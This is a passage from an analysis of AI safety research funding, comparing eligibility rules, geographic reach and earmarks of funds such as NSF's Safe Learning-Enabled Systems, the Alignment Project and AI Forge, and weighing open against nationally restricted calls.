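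Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides a large share of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. New donors from Anthropic would help less than you would expect from their number, because many already share Coefficient Giving's views and may give through it or similar advisers.

Money from AI companies and from foundations whose donors hold AI shares may also disappear at the same time. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". For example, a joint fund might receive £10 million a year each from a government, an AI company and a foundation of this kind. If AI valuations halved and the company and the foundation halved their contributions, the fund would shrink from £30 million to £20 million. If the foundation's wealth were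 unrelated to AI, the fund would shrink only to £25 million. Government money has risks too, as NSF's cancelled grants showed in 2025, but they depend much less on the price of AI shares.

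## Who can apply, and where the money goes

Government money depends less on AI share prices than company and foundation money does, but governments often want to spend it at home. NSF accepted applications to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems only from US institutions, and DARPA and NSF built AI Forge around US universities. The other three funds have accepted applications from any country.

| Fund | Where applicants can be | Who can lead a project | What companies can do |
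|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US | Universities, colleges and research nonprofits | Collaborate, but not apply |
| Alignment Project | Any country | Universities, nonprofits, companies, and independent researchers with a host | Lead |
| AI Safety Fund | Any country | Universities, nonprofits and companies | Lead |
| 2026 joint call | Any country | Universities and nonprofits | Join a team |
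| AI Forge | US | Universities that join the forum | Not lead |

NSF based eligibility on where an institution was located. The call contains no citizenship test, so an Indian or Chinese professor at an American university could lead a project. Community colleges, museums and observatories could also apply. A US university could spend part of a grant at a foreign campus, such as Carnegie Mellon's in Rwanda, if it explained why the work had to happen there. Companies couldn't propose projects but could help with them, since NSF's sample list of project staff includes a company employee as an unpaid collaborator.

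The Alignment Project's rules are much broader, but they are easier to meet in some countries than in others. The UK AI Security Institute defines an academic institution as one that can receive money from its own country's research funding agency. Universities in Britain, the US and the EU, which the guidance uses as examples, can easily show this. A university in a country without a strong national funder may find it harder, though it might be able to apply as a nonprofit.

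Lead applicants also need an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the project. This excludes most doctoral students in Britain, where universities usually treat them as students rather than employees. Many German universities employ their doctoral researchers, who could therefore lead a project.

An organisation that sells goods or services may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 of a certain type of British subsidy over three financial years. This rule probably affects mainly British firms, since a start-up in Bangalore, for example, is unlikely to have received any of that subsidy.

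The UK AI Security Institute checks every applicant's legal registration and finances, and looks for signs of fraud and money laundering. It has no nationality rule and publishes no list of excluded countries. The checks it describes don't cover whether a foreign university works with its country's armed forces, but it can make further checks and doesn't specify what they cover.

### How many times a university can enter

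AI Forge accepts one abstract per university in each cycle. NSF and AISI set no limit on applications per institution, but NSF limited how many proposals each person could join, counting consultants as well as investigators. If someone exceeded the limit, NSF would keep the earliest and return the others unread, so a team could lose its application because one consultant had joined too many.

The difference matters most to universities with several strong groups. The Alignment Project received at least 800 applications from 466 institutions, or about 1.7 each on average. A limit of one application per institution would have excluded at least 334 applications. Stanford won three of the ten grants that have detailed public descriptions, but could have won only one under AI Forge's rule.

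The limit helps smaller universities, because a famous one can't submit a large number of applications. It also moves part of the selection inside each university, where outsiders can't see it. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* illustrates how this can work. In June 2026, the university's research office prepared a single reply to DARPA's request for information about AI Forge, and professors could not reply on their own. Researchers had 250 words to describe their achievements, including any related work with defence companies, and 250 for their facilities, but the office did not promise to include everyone.

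That was a survey of what universities could do, not a competition for grants. But if research offices pick their AI Forge entries in a similar way, they may prefer an established laboratory with defence contracts to a newcomer with a better idea.

### From 42 countries to eight

According to UK AISI, the 466 institutions were in 42 countries. The UK government says the 60 winning projects are in eight countries but doesn't list the countries. Of the ten projects with detailed descriptions, five are in Canada (including LawZero, in Montréal), four are in the US and one is in Germany. Britain is very likely among the other five countries. The ten projects are not a random sample, so each country's share of all 60 could be quite different.

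Each country's share of the money is harder to estimate than its share of the awards. CIFAR's four grants are about 7% of the awards, but their first year costs about £360,000, or 1.3% of £27 million. LawZero's grant could raise Canada's share considerably.

Even in a fair competition, a country that sends one or two applications will usually win nothing, so the fall from 42 countries to eight may not be strong evidence that applicants from most countries had a worse chance. The table shows how many countries would win at least one of the 60 awards, on average, if all 800 applications had the same chance.

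| Invented spread of applications | Countries expected to win |
|---|---|
| Evenly across all 42 countries | About 33 |
| Half from four countries, the rest spread evenly | About 25 |
| 90% from four countries, the rest spread evenly | About 10 |

Applications from outside the countries that applied most probably had a lower success rate, because the winners came from only eight countries. That would be unsurprising only if a few countries had sent nearly all the applications. This is possible, since alignment research is concentrated in a few places and AISI ran the call in English, but it would be extreme for four countries to have sent 90% of them. AISI could easily check success rates by country, because every applicant had to state the organisation's country on the form.

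### Why some countries may have done worse

The simplest explanation is that the strongest proposals came from places with established AI research. AISI assessed each team's expertise and track record, and both are easier to build at a university where colleagues already work on the subject.

Existing networks may also have helped some applicants. Reviewers could see applicants' names and employers, and links to their profiles and previous work. Brooks notes that at least three of CIFAR's four winners already held CIFAR research chairs. But CIFAR gives these chairs to leading AI researchers, so the same people might have won under anonymous review.

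AISI ran its first due diligence checks at the start, which could have removed some applications before anyone read them for quality. Payment in arrears could have discouraged organisations with small reserves from applying, especially in countries where borrowing is expensive.

The published figures don't show which of these explanations is right. AISI has published the number of countries represented among applications and awards, but not among shortlisted applications or those that failed checks. Suppose 40 applications came from India. If 20 failed the first checks, due diligence would be the most likely cause. If all 40 passed but none reached the shortlist, the likely cause would be either weaker proposals or reviewers' unfamiliarity with the applicants. If five reached the shortlist and then withdrew, the grant terms would be worth examining.

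These figures would not distinguish weak proposals from good ones by unknown teams. To tell them apart, AISI could remove the names from a sample of applications and ask new reviewers to score the problem statements. If the Indian proposals scored much higher this time, reputation probably counted against them in the first review. Neither the figures nor the new scores would show how many people never applied because they doubted they could cover the costs.

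### Canadian and Australian money

Canada reserved its contribution for "cutting-edge Canadian research" (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). Canada's industry department funds such research through the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and CIFAR distributes the institute's money.

A Government of Canada record lists a C$27 million agreement for AI safety research, running from November 2024 to March 2029. The agreement probably pays for CIFAR's program, in which case the Alignment Project accounts for less than 4% of it. The agreement's expected results include producing knowledge that Canadian policymakers can use and developing and retaining skilled people. A grant to a strong team in Brazil might advance the science more, but it would do little for either aim.

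Canadian money can still support work with people abroad. For another safety project, on the reliability of information, CIFAR lists seven researchers, four of whom work at American organisations.

An earmark doesn't necessarily hurt applicants from other countries. Suppose a fund has £20 million to spend anywhere, enough for 40 projects at £500,000 each, and Canada adds £1 million for two Canadian projects. If two Canadian proposals already rank in the top 40, Canada's money pays for them and frees £1 million for the next two on the list, wherever those come from. If the best Canadian proposals rank 60th and 70th, Canada's money funds them and no other applicant is affected. The earmark would hurt applicants only if the fund assumed it covered Canadians and stopped considering them for general money, and then it would hurt only Canadians who didn't get the earmarked money.

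There is some evidence that the Alignment Project did not do this. LawZero isn't among the four projects CIFAR chose, so another backer is presumably paying for it. But CIFAR's winners may have received less than they would have from the general pool. All four got the same sum, which suggests CIFAR set a standard amount instead of matching each team's budget.

Australia has published much less about its contribution. The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists shaping AI development "in Australia's interests" among its goals but doesn't mention the Alignment Project. Nothing published shows that the Australian government reserved its money for Australians, though it may have. Australia was announced as a backer five months after applications closed, when it was too late for Australian researchers to apply.

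### A strong proposal from a country that pays nothing

Researchers can win a grant from the Alignment Project even if their government doesn't contribute to it. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen has a grant from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although no German body backs the project. Stanford, Yale and MIT also have grants, although the project's American backers are companies and foundations, not the US government.

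A proposal from a country that hasn't paid into the fund needs a backer whose money has no national restriction. A fund that relies more on earmarks has fewer of these backers. If half of a £20 million fund were reserved for researchers in the countries that paid in, a team in Kenya could compete for only £10 million, even though the organisers would advertise the fund as global.

### China, India, Africa and Latin America

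Institutions in these places could not apply to NSF's program, with a narrow exception for American universities' foreign campuses, and AI Forge is no more accessible to them. Their researchers would first have to move to an American university, which may help the field but does little to build a research group in Nairobi or São Paulo.

The Alignment Project was open to all of them. None of the ten projects with detailed descriptions is in China, India, Africa or Latin America, but some of the other 50 may be. Canada, the US and Germany take three of the eight places, and Britain probably takes a fourth, so probably only four are left for the rest of the world.

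The AI Safety Fund also promised at its launch to support researchers around the world. Of the 11 winners in its second round, seven are American, two (Apollo Research and Faculty AI) are in London, and one is in Toronto. The location of the eleventh, the Institute for Decentralized AI, is less clear. The fund's choice of subjects may have limited the number of qualified applicants, since few organisations anywhere can test whether a model helps with dangerous virology.

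The partners have not announced any awards from the joint call on interacting agents, so only its rules can be judged. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, applicants had until 8 August 2026, and the partners ran two online briefings before then. One started at midnight in Beijing (9.30pm in Delhi) and the other at 10pm (7.30pm in Delhi). The Alignment Project also held a briefing at midnight Beijing time, though AISI recorded that one. These late hours are a small obstacle, but applicants without contacts in the field rely on briefings more than those who can ask a colleague how a funder thinks.

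Applicants from many countries are especially useful for this call because the agents it covers will often come from different countries. A buying agent in Lagos may negotiate with a selling agent in Shenzhen under different laws and in a second language. Researchers who know both markets would be more likely to notice how such a negotiation could go wrong.

### Should a fund restrict its applicants?

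The usual argument for restricting grants to domestic applicants is that taxpayers should benefit from what they pay for. A domestic grant trains people whom the government can later hire or consult, and leaves equipment and experience in the country. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, defended CIFAR's grants partly on these grounds, linking them to "long-term economic resilience" and Canada's standing in AI. The UK government justified even the open Alignment Project in national terms, as a way for researchers from Britain and its partners to shape the field.

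The argument for an open call is that Britain benefits from a good alignment method wherever someone invents it, as long as the inventor publishes it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a British project would produce findings worth £3 million to Britain and provide training worth another £1 million. An Indian project would be a better use of British money if its findings were worth £5 million to Britain, but not if they were worth only £3.5 million. The disagreement is therefore about whether the extra value of the best foreign proposals exceeds the value of having the work done at home.

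For alignment research, that gap could be large. The field is small and the useful skills are unusual, so the best person for a problem in complexity theory or the statistics of rare events may live anywhere. A misaligned system could also harm people outside the country where it was built. The UK AI Security Institute calls expanding the field "a shared international priority".

One weakness of open calls is that Germany has less reason to contribute if Britain will pay for good German proposals. An earmark can help by giving a government something to show its own voters. Canada might not have joined without one, although CIFAR might have spent the same money on the same researchers through its own program.

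Security is a better reason for restricting some projects than for restricting a whole fund. A government could reasonably limit who sees classified data or the internal workings of a leading model. Keeping foreign universities out of AI Forge protects any sensitive information researchers see during a project, and it directs the money and training to Americans. But it does much less to keep the findings from a rival, since DARPA wants them to be open.

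A fund could therefore accept applications from anywhere and restrict only the projects that need sensitive access. The Alignment Project comes close to this, since AISI decides any limits on publication case by case. Its openness does little for new applicants at the moment, though, because all three international funds had closed to applications by mid-August 2026. Of the five funds, only AI Forge has promised another competition, and researchers outside the United States can't enter it.
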